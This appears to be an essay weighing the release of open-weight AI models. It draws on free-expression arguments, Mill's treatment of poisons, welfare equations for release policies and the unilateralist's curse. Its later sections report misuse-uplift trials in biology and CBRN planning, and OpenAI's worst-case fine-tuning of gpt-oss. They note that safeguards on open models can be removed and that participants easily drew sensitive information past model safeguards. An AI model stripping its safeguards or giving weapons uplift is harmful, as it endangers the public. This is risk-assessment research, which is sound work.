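Librarians who adopt David Ward's rights-based defence of free expression would still need the argument from consequences for one of their most familiar disputes, the removal of books. Ward, a philosopher writing in the same issue as Woodward, held that rights take precedence over utility, so nobody can defeat a right to free expression merely by pointing to bad consequences. But he meant a right not to suffer interference, which does not oblige anyone to supply a printing press or pay for an exhibition. He thought that taxpayers would violate nobody's rights by removing *Huckleberry Finn* from a public library, because they may choose what to pay for. He advised the librarian to warn them about the long-term consequences.

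For AI, a right of this kind would protect a developer that wants to publish its weights from a government that wants to stop it, but it would not entitle anyone to weights that a developer prefers to keep private. IFLA's right of access to knowledge is broader, but Ward thought rights became less plausible when they required other people to provide something.

Rights can also conflict. Woodward mentions conflicts between access to information and the protection of privacy or property, and a right to publish weights could conflict with other people's right to life. Woodward describes a theory in which people have definite duties but look to consequences when two duties conflict. Ward also lets utility decide when the rights on each side are equally strong. On either view, consequences can settle the matter once someone has shown that the rights conflict. That may be hard to show, because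 an attacker who used the model would do the killing, and the developer may not have known him or helped him in particular.

The philosopher T. M. Scanlon proposed a way to decide such cases in 1972. According to MIT OpenCourseWare's lecture notes, *Scanlon's "A Theory of Freedom of Expression"*, he argued that a state may not restrict expression on the grounds that it will give people false beliefs or persuade them that a harmful act is worth doing. He thought that citizens who regard themselves as rational and independent could not let the state make those judgements for them. But he did not extend the same protection to expression, such as information about making nerve gas, that gives people the means to do what they already wanted to do.

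By this standard, a state may not suppress a model for making a persuasive case for revolution, but may consider suppressing one that helps people make chemical weapons. The line is not always clear. In an example from the lecture notes, someone tells a robber that a certain bank has lax security, which gives him both a reason to choose that bank and a means of robbing it. General-purpose models make the problem worse because people can get political arguments and laboratory advice from the same weights, so a state that bans the weights to block the advice also removes the arguments.

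The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Freedom of Speech* points out that a legal right to free speech can be justified by welfare alone. The de facto right of access that Doyle's argument supports can be justified the same way. A utilitarian who supports a legal right to free speech still has to decide whether it should cover model weights.

### Corn dealers and poisons

Mill's own exceptions help show whether his case extends that far. He writes that "no one pretends that actions should be as free as opinions," then gives the example of a speaker outside a corn dealer's house whose opinion loses its protection because he is instigating a mob.

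Jacobson argues that the exception does not depend on how harmful the opinion is. Mill believed that the slogan "property is theft" would leave both rich and poor worse off if it caught on, but still thought the press should be free to print it. The speaker outside the house is inciting a riot, which Jacobson compares to fraud and conspiracy, other acts people commit with words. Riley instead thinks that Mill defended free expression as a generally useful policy, much like free trade, and allowed exceptions when speech causes severe damage.

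Neither interpretation clearly protects open weights. On Riley's reading, a severe enough danger could justify interference. On Jacobson's, Mill's absolute protection covers people who profess or discuss opinions, and a company that uploads model weights is not obviously doing either. The corn-dealer example gives little reason to restrict weights, because the company is not inciting anybody, and the people who download the weights are not part of a mob and have plenty of time to think. But the example also gives little reason to think that Mill's defence of opinions covers weights.

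Mill's discussion of poisons, in the fifth chapter of *On Liberty*, is a closer comparison. If people used poisons only for murder, he says, the government would be right to ban them. Because people also need them for innocent purposes, he looks for precautions that obstruct murderers and almost nobody else. The law can require a warning label, since any buyer would want to know that the bottle contains poison. It can require the seller to record the time of sale, the buyer's name and address, the exact quality and quantity sold, and the buyer's stated purpose. If the buyer has no prescription, it can also require a witness. But Mill rejects requiring a medical certificate for every purchase, because that would always make poisons more expensive for legitimate users and sometimes make them impossible to get.

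He expected these records to cause honest buyers little trouble while making it much harder to misuse a poison without detection. A closed model's provider can do something similar by checking customers' identities and recording suspicious requests. An open-weight model's developer can attach a warning, and a website can keep a list of those who download it, but neither can track people who get copies from someone else. Buyers who run out of poison have to return to the shop, whereas one person who downloads a model can supply everyone else.

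A register also works mainly by making punishment likely, so it deters only people who fear punishment. Mill could accept this weakness for poison because a poisoner usually kills few people before the police catch him, but someone who released an engineered virus might kill a great many. For a model with a dangerous capability, Mill's reasoning therefore supports controlled access rather than a complete ban or unrestricted publication. It does not support limiting access to a short list of approved institutions, which would exclude honest users much as the medical certificate would have.

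Mill warns that governments can abuse the power to prevent crime more easily than the power to punish it, because almost every legitimate freedom makes some crime easier to commit. The warning applies to any scheme for restricting dangerous models.

### Ideas, data and working capability

Publishing a model's weights spreads both information and a tool. Bostrom's account of information hazards, the risks that arise from spreading true information, helps distinguish the two. These risks can come from data, such as the genetic sequence of a lethal virus, or from a general idea. A well-prepared team might need only the idea of using nuclear fission in a bomb, because it could work out the details itself.

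Bostrom also describes an attention hazard, which can arise even when all the information is public. There are so many ways to do harm that anyone who identifies the most effective ones saves an attacker a long search. Trying to suppress information can also draw attention to it. Peter Wright's memoir *Spycatcher*, which Bostrom calls rather dull, became a bestseller in the 1980s after Margaret Thatcher tried to ban it.

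He treats risks from AI systems separately from most information hazards. In what he calls an artificial intelligence hazard, the threat comes mainly from the program's own ability to reason. He was thinking of systems that would surpass humans, but the distinction is also useful for less capable ones. A developer could remove every known virus sequence from a model's training data and still produce a model that can read a new paper or diagnose a failed experiment.

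Mill's case is strongest for ideas, because people have to discuss them to find out whether they are true. It is weaker for data such as a gene sequence, which researchers may need to develop a vaccine but nobody needs to debate in the same way. A working capability is not an opinion, so the case for spreading it, like the case for selling poisons, rests on the practical good that people can do with it.

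Bostrom noted in 2011 that the genomes of smallpox, Ebola and the 1918 influenza virus were already public, so a model that only repeated them would add little danger. But if most would-be attackers lack skill rather than data, a model that supplied the skill could add a great deal of danger even if it revealed nothing secret. Only experiments can establish how much skill a particular model supplies.

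### Books and weights compared

Books and open weights still have much in common. Both carry knowledge that other people produced. Their publishers usually cannot tell what readers or users intend, and most intend no harm. *Are Language Models More Like Libraries or Like Librarians?* (2024) examines bibliotechnism, the view that language models are cultural technologies like libraries, which transmit information but have no beliefs, desires or intentions. Even if this view is correct, a model could still be more dangerous than a shelf of books, because the danger depends on how much a user can do with it.

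A model resembles a reference service only up to a point. *Control Search Rankings, Control the World* (2025), a paper on search engines, points out that librarians do not answer requests blindly and can use discretion in choosing what the library holds. Once a user has removed a model's safeguards, it offers personal help without that discretion.

The main differences affect several of the six premises of the library argument.

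| Difference | Printed book | Open-weight model | Premises affected |
|---|---|---|---|
| Effort | The reader has to find, understand and combine the relevant passages. | The user can ask about a specific problem. | 3 (wide benefits) and 4 (little added harm) |
| Tutoring | Every reader gets the same text. | The user can ask follow-up questions and get mistakes corrected. | 3 and 4 |
| Autonomous action | The reader does all the work. | With access to other software, the model can write and run programs itself. | 2 (harmless purposes) and 4 |
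| Testing | Nobody can reliably measure a novel's effect on its readers in advance. | The developer can test for particular abilities before release. | 5 (mistakes and abuse by restricters) |
| Recall | Libraries can withdraw their copies, and other copies may become scarce. | Anyone with the files can make perfect copies at almost no cost. | 6 (a firm rule of open access) |

Premise 4 is the most vulnerable. A textbook is a poor substitute for a patient tutor, so the existence of textbooks does not show that publishing a capable model would add little harm, though the existence of an equally capable open-weight model might. A model's quick answers and help with mistakes also increase the benefits in premise 3, since students and vaccine researchers want them. A model could therefore be both more useful and more dangerous than any book, and a utilitarian would have to estimate the size of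 each effect.

Premise 2 remains true, because most people who download a model have harmless purposes, but it is less reassuring than it was for books. A hostile reader with a chemistry textbook can still do only one person's work, whereas someone with enough computers can run many copies of a model at once. A very small share of users could therefore do a much larger share of the harm.

Testing weakens the part of premise 5 that concerns honest mistakes. Doyle's claim that nobody can tell in advance which ideas will do harm is plausible for novels and political pamphlets, but less so for a model that testers have watched guide beginners through a dangerous procedure. But testers can misjudge a model, and premise 5 is also about abuse. A company that sells access to a closed model has a financial interest in finding its rivals' open models dangerous, and better tests would not remove that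 interest.

The difficulty of recalling published models affects premise 6, because rule utilitarians expect to improve their rules as they learn from the results. If librarians find that a firm rule of open access was too broad, they can apply a narrower one to the books already on their shelves, whereas developers can apply a narrower rule only to models they have not yet published.

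## Formal models of the release decision

A developer cannot recall a published model, and the harm the model adds depends on what attackers and defenders could have obtained without it. Commey (2026), in *Who Does Withholding Delay?*, ranks release policies by their total effect on welfare, with equations that account for both facts. The paper's main idea is that restriction is a precaution only if it delays attackers more than defenders. A state agency may be able to steal a model or use a foreign one, while a small utility or a volunteer who maintains free software may have no such alternative.

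Equations can show which quantities would change the release decision and how large they would have to be, but they cannot establish how dangerous an AI model is.

### Actors, policies and welfare

Using examples from cybersecurity, Commey divides the people a release affects into three groups. Sophisticated adversaries, such as state agencies and organised criminals, can look for a substitute if the developer withholds its model. Opportunistic misusers have few resources and usually act only when a model is easy to get. Distributed defenders are the many separate organisations and volunteers who find and repair weaknesses.

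The developer chooses among four policies:

- **Controlled access:** people use the model through the developer's service or another gate.
- **Defender-first release:** selected defenders get the model immediately, and everyone can download the weights later.
- **Safeguarded open weights:** the developer publishes the weights immediately with safeguards, which a skilled user can remove.
- **Minimally restricted open weights:** the developer publishes them immediately with few safeguards.

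The welfare that a policy produces is

*W* = ∫ e^(−ρt) [*b* − *H*(t)] dt − *I*,

where the integral runs from the release decision into the indefinite future. The benefits per year, *b*, include privacy, competition and the freedom to inspect and adapt a model. The harm per year, *H*, has two parts. One depends on how far the adversaries' capability exceeds the defenders', and grows faster as that gap widens. The other is the cost of opportunistic misuse. The last term, *I*, is a one-time expected loss. For open weights, it represents harm that persists because nobody can recall the copies.

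The discount rate, ρ, makes later benefits and harms count for less. At Commey's baseline of 0.35, welfare a year from now counts about 70% as much as welfare today, and a permanent benefit of 1 per year is worth 1/0.35, or about 2.86. Many utilitarians refuse to discount welfare just because it comes later, but they might still accept a high rate here as a rough allowance for models going out of date.

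The one-time loss resembles *pL*, the probability of a catastrophe multiplied by its size. Commey does not calculate it, so anyone who uses his equations has to supply a figure. For a model that might help someone make a biological weapon, people disagree mostly about that figure.

### Who finds a substitute first

If the developer restricts access, each group has to wait until it finds an adequate substitute. Commey assumes that a group finds one at a constant rate, λ per year, so its average wait is 1/λ years. In his baseline, sophisticated adversaries have a rate of 0.95 and wait about 1.05 years, and defenders have a rate of 0.70 and wait about 1.43 years.

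Someone who gets a substitute at time *T* keeps it from then on. The discounted value of that access is the integral of e^(−ρt) from *T* onwards, which equals e^(−ρT)/ρ. Nobody knows *T* in advance, but with a constant rate the average of e^(−ρT) is λ/(λ + ρ). A group's expected discounted access under restriction is therefore

*A* = λ / [ρ(λ + ρ)].

Under restriction, a group's access rises with λ, the rate at which it finds substitutes, so adversaries get more access than defenders exactly when they find substitutes faster. At the baseline, adversaries get 0.95/(0.35 × 1.30), or about 2.09, and defenders get 0.70/(0.35 × 1.05), or about 1.90. Immediate publication would give both groups the maximum of 2.86, which adds 0.95 for defenders and 0.77 for adversaries.

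A policymaker may care more about a fixed period, such as the next year. If *q* is how useful the model is to a group, publication adds an expected capability of *q*e^(−λH) after *H* years, because e^(−λH) is the chance that the group would still lack a substitute.

Commey gives two examples in which publication helps adversaries more than defenders. In the first, adversaries find substitutes at a rate of 0.2 and defenders at a rate of 1.5, and the model is equally useful to both. Publication then adds about 3.7 times as much to the adversaries' capability over a year as to the defenders'. In the second, adversaries find substitutes faster than defenders, at rates of 2 and 0.5, but the model is five times as useful to adversaries. Publication then adds 0.68 to the adversaries' capability and 0.61 to the defenders'.

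Opportunistic misusers have hardly any substitutes for the model, so they gain nearly all of its usefulness. Anyone who argues that "the bad actors already have it" therefore has to specify which bad actors they mean.

### When broad release beats controlled access

To find a tipping point, Commey simplifies the harm so that each unit of adversary capability always does the same damage. Suppose that adversaries could never find a substitute, and that controlled access would then beat broad release by an amount *G*. Let *M* be the discounted harm that sophisticated adversaries would do if they had the model from the start. When they can find substitutes, restriction fails to prevent a share λ/(λ + ρ) of that harm. Broad release overtakes controlled access when this share reaches *G*/*M*. Writing θ for *G*/*M*, the threshold is

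λ* = ρθ / (1 − θ).

If *G* is half of *M*, the threshold is 0.35 per year, an average wait of about 2.9 years. If *G* is 80% of *M*, the threshold is 1.4 per year, an average wait of about nine months. Above the threshold, broad release is the better choice because restriction prevents less harm, even though publishing the model does as much damage as before.

Sometimes there is no threshold. If *G* is larger than *M*, opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss are so harmful that controlled access is better no matter how fast adversaries find substitutes. If *G* is negative, the benefits of openness are so large that broad release is better even if adversaries would never find a substitute.

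In Commey's full equations, harm grows faster as the gap widens. With the baseline inputs, controlled access is better than safeguarded open weights only if sophisticated adversaries would find a substitute at a rate below about 0.34 per year, which means taking about three years or more on average. Controlled access would be better however quickly they could find one if the one-time loss were more than about 3.2 times its baseline value, or if opportunistic misuse did more than about 2.4 times as much harm as in the baseline.

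The baseline one-time loss is about 39% of the total benefits of safeguarded release. The loss has to reach roughly 1.3 times those benefits before substitutes stop mattering. Someone who thinks a model carries even a small chance of a major epidemic could easily estimate a loss above that threshold, while someone who thinks the chance is negligible would estimate a much lower one.

Commey also considers a hostile state that already has an adequate model of its own. Restricting a domestic model then doesn't reduce that state's capability, but may deprive domestic defenders of a useful tool. Controlled access is still better if the misuse and unrecoverable losses it prevents outweigh the protection and other benefits people give up.

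### Whether a defender-first window works

A defender-first release gives useful protection only if the selected defenders finish deploying it before adversaries find a substitute and before the developer publishes the weights. If defenders deploy at a rate μ and the window lasts τ years, the chance of this is

μ/(μ + λ) × (1 − e^(−(μ + λ)τ)),

where λ is the adversaries' rate. Commey's baseline for μ is 2.5, an average of about five months. His equations put the best window at 1.72 years, which gives defenders about a 72% chance. A one-year window would give them 70%, and even an endless one would not improve on 72%. Extra time helps little once adversaries have probably caught up.

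A window is much less likely to work when defenders are slow. With μ at 0.5 and the adversaries' rate at 4, a one-year window works only 11% of the time. This might be the case in biology if, as Dario Amodei fears, attackers could act quickly while defenders needed years. If defenders took five years on average to deploy protection and adversaries took one year on average to find a substitute, no window, however long, could have more than a 17% chance of working.

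Landolt, Lorenz and colleagues (2026), in *The Oracle's Gambit*, are more optimistic about defender-first release. They model a contest over software flaws. The attacker has to find a flaw, write an exploit and use it. The defender has to find the flaw, write a patch, test it and ship it, then wait for users to install it. Each step has some chance of succeeding each week, and a better AI model raises that chance.

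When both sides move from GPT-4o to the much stronger Claude Mythos Preview, attack frequency rises from 0.27 to 0.34 on the paper's scale, while the defenders' welfare hardly changes. Both sides work faster, but users still take about nine weeks to install a patch, so an attacker who is ready earlier has longer to do damage. If defenders get Mythos Preview 24 weeks early, attack frequency falls back to 0.27.

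Landolt and colleagues found that a defender-first release was best in 80% to 95% of their simulations, depending on the new model being released. They estimated the chance of success at each step by asking a language model to play five security experts, and the simulations allowed for disagreement among the five. But in every simulation the attacker had to use the older model until the window closed, and could not steal the new one or download a rival of similar quality. In Commey's equations, the best window shrinks towards zero as adversaries find substitutes faster.

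### Results with illustrative inputs

Commey combined all of this in a computer calculation, using illustrative inputs rather than estimates from data. The table shows his totals at his baseline, with a breakdown that follows from his equations. The units have no meaning outside the calculation, so only the order and relative sizes matter.

| Policy | Benefits | Harm from sophisticated adversaries, after defence | Opportunistic misuse | One-time loss | Cost of delay | Welfare |
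|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Defender-first, 1.72 years | 0.75 | 1.04 | 0.40 | 0.21 | 0.17 | −1.07 |
| Safeguarded open weights | 0.97 | 1.03 | 0.67 | 0.38 | 0 | −1.11 |
| Controlled access | 0.23 | 1.62 | 0.07 | 0 | 0 | −1.46 |
| Minimally restricted open weights | 1.14 | 0.81 | 1.77 | 0.52 | 0 | −1.96 |

Controlled access prevents nearly all opportunistic misuse, but it does badly because adversaries find substitutes while many defenders are waiting for access. Minimally restricted weights help defenders the most but also give amateurs the most opportunity for misuse. The safeguards make a large difference even though skilled users can remove them, because Commey assumes they deter 62% of opportunistic misuse and reduce defenders' effectiveness by only 13%.

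Defender-first release ranks first by a narrow margin. It beats safeguarded open weights because its window postpones opportunistic misuse and the one-time loss, and the discount rate makes postponed harm count for less. The defenders' head start does not explain the advantage, since sophisticated adversaries do about the same harm under both policies. If the one-time loss counted in full whenever it occurred, the best window length would be zero and immediate safeguarded release would rank first. A utilitarian who rejects discounting should therefore not rely on this ranking.

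The baseline also favors immediate release in one respect. It assumes that selected defenders take five months on average to turn the AI model into protection, but that defenders can use it effectively as soon as it is released publicly. Commey tested delays of up to nine months after publication, and broad release looked worse when defenders took longer than sophisticated adversaries to use the weights.

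He then tried 2,048 combinations of inputs, spread evenly over ranges he chose. In the revised version of the paper, safeguarded open weights were best in 43.6% of the combinations, defender-first release in 31.3%, controlled access in 18.3% and minimally restricted open weights in 6.8%. The July version, which varied fewer inputs, gave 43.8%, 32.1%, 15.9% and 8.2% respectively.

Safeguarded open release wins in 43.6% of the combinations Commey tried. This share, like the others, is not the probability that a policy is right for any actual model, because nobody knows which combinations are realistic. If he had included more cases with severe misuse, controlled access would have won more often.

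He showed this by repeating the July calculation with narrower and wider ranges. Controlled access was best in about 6% of the combinations with the narrower ranges and 30% with the wider ones. Minimally restricted weights were best in 0.6% and 16.6%, respectively. Neither advocates nor opponents of open weights can use such figures as evidence that their policy usually does the most good.

How the winner changes with each input is more informative. In the July version, controlled access won in 0.8% of combinations in the quarter with the least opportunistic misuse and 38.4% in the quarter with the most. Its share changed less with the speed of adversaries relative to defenders, from 25.7% in the quarter where adversaries were slowest to 11.4% in the quarter where they were fastest. Within these ranges, the case for control depended more on how many amateurs a release would enable, and how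 much damage they would do, than on the speed of spies and criminal groups.

Commey lists several quantities that nobody has measured, including how long each group needs to find a substitute, how much harm newly enabled attackers would do, and how long defenders take to turn access into working protection. He also warns against trusting a developer's own ranking, because a company can profit from a restriction that makes nobody safer or from a release whose misuse harms other people.

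### The unilateralist's curse

Commey's equations describe one developer's choice, but several developers may be able to release similar models. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, studied what happens when each member of a group can act alone and the action affects everyone.

Suppose five developers have equally dangerous models, and releasing any of them would do more harm than good. Each developer studies the question honestly but has a 10% chance of wrongly concluding that release would be beneficial. The chance that all five get it right is 0.9^5, or 59%, so the chance that at least one releases is 41%. In general, if *N* developers each have a probability *p* of making this mistake, the chance of a release is 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*. At a 10% error rate, this is 65% for ten developers and 88% for twenty.

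The unilateralist's curse arises when any member of a group can act alone, so the most optimistic member decides for everyone. The larger the group, the more likely its most optimistic member is badly wrong. The problem resembles the winner's curse in auctions, in which the highest bidder tends to have overestimated the item's value.

The calculation assumes that every developer wants what is best for everyone, that a release would have the same value whoever made it, and that the developers' mistakes are independent. It also assumes that each developer acts on its own judgement without considering why the others have held back.

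AI companies do not fit all of these assumptions. A company that would profit from a release may be more likely to convince itself that the release is safe, which would raise *p*. The companies may also make the same mistakes. If all five rely on a single test with a 10% chance of missing the danger, the chance of a harmful release is 10% rather than 41%, but all five might release together if the test fails.

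*Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, a forum post, challenges the assumption that people act naively. A rational developer would recognise that its decision matters only if nobody else releases the model, and that in that case the others have probably seen reasons for caution. But if every developer held back on this basis, their restraint would no longer be evidence of what they had seen. In the post's solution, each developer therefore acts on a favourable impression only some of the time.

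With 15 developers whose impressions are right 75% of the time, each developer who thinks a model is beneficial would release it only about 15% of the time. By the post's formulas, this lowers the chance that a harmful model is released from 99% to about 43%, but the developers would also withhold a beneficial model about 18% of the time. Majority voting would be wrong in only about 2% of cases.

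One developer's release can also undermine the others' restraint. *Risk Sources and Risk Management Measures in Support of Standards* (2024) points out that malicious users can turn to the unrestricted model. In Commey's equations, each rival that might publish an equivalent model adds to the rate at which adversaries find substitutes. Four rivals with a rate of 0.1 each would bring it to 0.4, above the baseline threshold of 0.34. A developer may therefore achieve little by holding back alone, even if a rule binding all five developers would do a great deal of good.

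Commey's equations represent this case imperfectly because they treat adversaries' and defenders' searches as independent, whereas a rival's open release would reach both groups on the same day.

### Conformity and excessive caution

Bostrom and colleagues recommend a "principle of conformity", under which people in this position would act alone less often. These people might share their evidence, require a larger expected benefit before acting, follow existing laws and customs, or vote. In the five-developer example, a majority vote would approve the harmful release less than 1% of the time, because at least three developers would have to make the same mistake independently.

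The principle gives rule utilitarians a reason to want a common rule for releases. Tony Doyle doubted that anyone can predict which works will do net harm, and he used that doubt to defend open libraries. The same doubt is also a reason not to let each developer decide alone that a dangerous model is safe to publish.

But the same arithmetic applies to people who can block a release. Suppose publishing a model would be beneficial, but five bodies must all approve it and each has a 10% chance of wrongly judging it harmful. The chance that at least one blocks it is again 41%. Bostrom and colleagues give the example of the United Nations Security Council, where any permanent member can veto a resolution. A licensing system that requires unanimous consent would replace a bias towards release with an equally strong bias against it. A majority vote avoids both, provided that the voters' errors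 are independent and they vote for the common good.

It is not obvious who should vote. A vote among developers that can build the model would exclude those that thought it too dangerous to build, which would skew the result towards release. It would also exclude the many other people a release would affect. If companies voted on one another's models, some would be voting on a competitor's product.

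Bostrom and colleagues raise a broader objection themselves, that conformity suppresses good ideas. Many advances came from people whom most of their contemporaries opposed, and they mention Daniel Ellsberg, who leaked the Pentagon Papers although most colleagues with access to them presumably thought he should not. They reply that people may remember the successes of such mavericks better than the failures. They also suggest that past societies may have been so deferential that the unilateralist's curse helped by pushing them towards a better balance.

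*The Unilateralist's "Curse" Is Mostly Good*, another forum post, develops the objection by arguing that loyalty, fear of punishment and the difficulty of finding better ways to do things already discourage people from acting alone. A general principle of conformity would therefore add to a caution that is often excessive. The post recommends that people who want to stop something argue from the specific harm it would do. This is a strong objection to making developers seek agreement before they publish ordinary models. It is weaker for dangerous models, because the post accepts that sharing weapons technology calls for particular caution, though it doubts that well-meaning people acting alone contribute much to that danger.

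Armstrong (2016) makes a similar distinction in *Response to the Unilateralist's Curse*. He thinks the curse often does little damage because institutions correct for it. For example, a chemist can advance a promising drug despite signs of side effects because later trials are meant to catch them. The curse matters most for rare disasters, poorly regulated activities and new technologies, and Armstrong expected future AI to involve all three.

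Developers can reverse a decision to withhold a model but cannot undo a release, so the risk of a harmful release grows each time they reconsider. If each of the five developers reconsiders once, with another independent 10% chance of error, the chance that at least one has released the harmful model rises from 41% to 65%.

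## Experiments on misuse and on safer open models

Commey had to assume how much harm newly enabled amateurs would do. Researchers have not measured this harm directly, but they have begun to test how much AI models help beginners with difficult technical work. Their results bear on the claim, borrowed from the defence of libraries, that access to any one source adds little to what an attacker could already do.

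Other researchers question whether developers have to choose between openness and safety. They have built models that never learn certain dangerous material, or that store it in a part the developer can delete before releasing the model.

### A laboratory trial with 153 novices

By early 2025 the best models were outscoring specialists on written biology tests. METR (2026), an organisation that evaluates AI systems, reports that OpenAI's o3 did better than 94% of expert virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialties. A high score on these tests doesn't show that a beginner could use the model to succeed in a laboratory, where much of the skill is manual.

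Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether AI helps novices do laboratory work in biology. They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, most of them undergraduates. They randomly assigned 77 to use the internet plus the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, and the other 76 to use the internet alone. For eight weeks in the summer of 2025, participants worked without human guidance in a fully equipped laboratory. Their five tasks resembled the steps of building a virus from its genetic sequence, though the virus they tried to make was a harmless one that scientists use to carry genes into cells. The staff who assessed the samples did not know which participants had used AI.

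The models ran without the usual misuse filters, so in that respect the conditions were closer to those of an open-weight model than of an ordinary commercial service.

The main outcome was whether a participant completed all three core tasks, which were growing human cells, assembling DNA and producing the virus. Four of the 77 people with AI did so (5.2%), compared with five of the 76 without it (6.6%). The AI group's success rate was 0.79 times the other group's, with a 95% confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62. The data are therefore compatible with AI either cutting a novice's chance of success by about three quarters or multiplying it by 2.6.

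The secondary results lean towards a modest benefit from AI. In the cell-growing task, 68.8% of the AI group succeeded, compared with 55.3% of the internet group, a difference that was not quite statistically significant. Among participants who attended nearly every session, the rates were 79.7% and 62.5%, a significant difference. The AI group also finished that task about six days sooner. The researchers divided the later tasks into 22 steps, and for 21 of these, a larger share of the AI group reached the step. An unplanned analysis pooled all five tasks and estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a 95% range from 0.74 to 2.62.

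The trial was too small given how hard the tasks proved to be. Hong and colleagues had planned for 18.8% of the internet group and 40.4% of the AI group to complete the core tasks. They calculate that, with so few successes, a trial of this size had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success, and a 73% chance of detecting a tripling. Missing a doubling matters a great deal to a utilitarian, because if AI doubled a malicious novice's chance of success, it would roughly double the expected harm from such people. The results are better evidence against a very large effect, such as a fivefold increase, at least for these models and users.

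The trial may have understated what an attacker could gain, because participants worked only during the sessions and many used the models poorly. Forty per cent of the AI group never uploaded a picture, although a photograph of a failed experiment might have helped a model diagnose it. Those who used the models more did no better at growing cells. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model. Between the second week and the eighth, people with AI came to think it somewhat less useful, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped them.

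Other features of the design made success easier than it would be for an attacker. The researchers supplied the laboratory and materials, simplified some tasks, and let participants do them separately instead of as one continuous project. Even someone who passed all five tasks would not have shown that they could set up a laboratory and complete the whole project alone. The study also provides little evidence about experts, who can recognise a wrong answer and ask a better question.

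Still, specialists and experienced forecasters, most of whom had expected a larger effect, moved closer together in their estimates of biological risk after seeing the data, according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *How Well Did Superforecasters and Experts Predict Wet Lab Skill Uplift*.

The models have changed since then. Writing for METR, one of the people who ran the trial notes that companies launched four new frontier models while it was under way. Organising the trial took four people more than a year and cost $1.9 million. The writer proposes running such trials about twice a year to check the quicker tests that companies use before each release, but adds that this works only where a release is more or less reversible, so the results would come too late for an open-weight model.

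The age of the models particularly weakens this trial as evidence for open release. If open-weight models trail the best closed ones by only a few months, those available in late 2026 are more capable than any model the participants used.

### Tests on computers and on paper

AI helps beginners far more when they answer questions on a computer than when they handle cells. In *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026) gave 57 novices problems from eight sets of biology questions and programming tasks, and allowed up to 13 hours for the longest. Novices with access to AI models were 4.16 times as accurate as those with only the internet (95% confidence interval 2.63 to 6.87). Novices with AI also beat experts without it on three of the four sets with expert scores.

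That comparison somewhat favors the novices, because the experts had only 15 to 30 minutes for each question. The study was also less tightly controlled than the laboratory trial. Ten participants alternated between working with and without AI, some found test questions posted online, and everyone knew which condition they were in. These weaknesses could explain part of the fourfold difference but probably not all of it.

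The models alone often scored higher than the novices using them, so the novices were not getting all the help the models could give. They could gain more by learning to use the same models better. This matters for open weights because users can keep a downloaded model for years while they and others learn to get more out of it.

Another finding from the study supports the case against restriction. Nearly 90% of participants reported little difficulty getting sensitive information from the models despite their safeguards. If closed models were this easy to question, releasing an equally capable open model would have added less danger than if closed models' safeguards worked perfectly. But the figure reflects participants' impressions of models from the first half of 2025, and developers of closed models can improve their safeguards in response.

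Answering a question is still far from carrying out an attack. *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026) describes a study that came somewhat closer by asking 527 non-experts to write plans. It tested an unnamed model before Amazon released it. Each participant played an invented attacker and planned either an attack with a chemical, biological or radiological weapon or the smuggling of nuclear material. Some used the model from the start, some had only a search engine, and some wrote a plan without the model and used it to improve the plan on a second day. Experts then scored the plans without knowing how the participants had produced them.

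By the study's criteria, the model gave material help in only one of the four fields, radiological weapons. It helped least in biology. Amazon then trained the model further and strengthened its content moderation, and in a retest it no longer crossed the threshold in any field. If the model were released with open weights, only the additional training could remain as a protection, and someone could undo it.

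The threshold for a material improvement was high. The improvement had to be statistically significant, equal at least a tenth of the scoring scale, and appear both when people wrote plans from scratch and when they revised them. On a scale of probabilities, a tenth is ten percentage points. For biological plans made with the model's help, the lowest of the experts' average estimates of the chance of mass casualties was 2.6%, so by that estimate even a rise from zero would have fallen well short of the threshold. A regulator might reasonably ignore so small a change in a test score, but someone calculating expected deaths could not ignore the same change in the probability of mass casualties.

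These estimates are also guesses about plans that nobody carried out. Experts can judge whether a plan contains mistakes more reliably than whether a determined person would notice and correct them.

The studies suggest that models in this period helped beginners much more with knowledge than with laboratory work. The claim that access to a model adds little to a would-be attacker's abilities had some support for novices doing laboratory work, but much less for anyone whose main obstacle was finding or understanding information. METR calls for trials with teams of experts, who might need the least help and about whom there is the least evidence. Such trials are harder to recruit for and to score.

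### OpenAI's tests of gpt-oss

A developer considering an open release has to ask what its model adds to those already available. OpenAI studied this before publishing its open-weight model gpt-oss-120b in August 2025, and *Estimating Worst-Case Frontier Risks of Open-Weight LLMs* (Wallace, Watkins and colleagues, 2025) describes the tests. Earlier developers had mostly reported how often the published version of a model refused harmful requests. These refusal rates are of limited use for open weights because users with enough data and effort can remove any open model's safeguards, as *Open Technical Problems in Open-Weight AI Model Risk Management* (Casper, O'Brien and colleagues, 2026) explains.

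OpenAI's researchers therefore tested versions they had altered to imitate what a skilled attacker might produce with a computing budget of a million dollars or more. They made one version as capable as they could in biology and another as capable as they could in cybersecurity. They compared both with o3, a leading closed model at the time, and with open-weight models from the Chinese developers DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba.

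In biology, the altered gpt-oss beat o3 by one point on a test of practical laboratory knowledge and did worse than o3 on OpenAI's other tests. On separate tests run with the nonprofit SecureBio, it matched o3 on average and scored three to five points higher than DeepSeek's R1. It was usually the most capable open-weight model, but on most tests an existing open-weight model did as well or nearly as well. It was still worse than human experts at finding errors in laboratory procedures.

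OpenAI rates a model's biology capability as "High" if it would meaningfully help novices create known biological threats. The company had judged o3 to be below that threshold, and its *gpt-oss-120b & gpt-oss-20b Model Card* (2025) reports that its internal safety group concluded the same of even the altered gpt-oss. Wallace and colleagues judged the marginal risk to be small. They acknowledged that the release might add some new biological capability but did not think it would advance the frontier much, and their findings contributed to the decision to release the model.

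This directly applies the argument from substitutes, and the result depends on which substitutes count. The researchers represented closed models in the biology tests with a version of o3 that complied with harmful requests, assuming that an attacker could get similar answers by evading o3's safeguards. If those safeguards would have stopped most attackers, o3 was a poor substitute and publishing gpt-oss added more than the comparison implies. The open-weight rivals were more clearly substitutes, since anyone could already download them. But the comparison with them probably overstates what gpt-oss added, because the researchers did not give the rivals the same worst-case treatment and so underestimated what an attacker could make of them.

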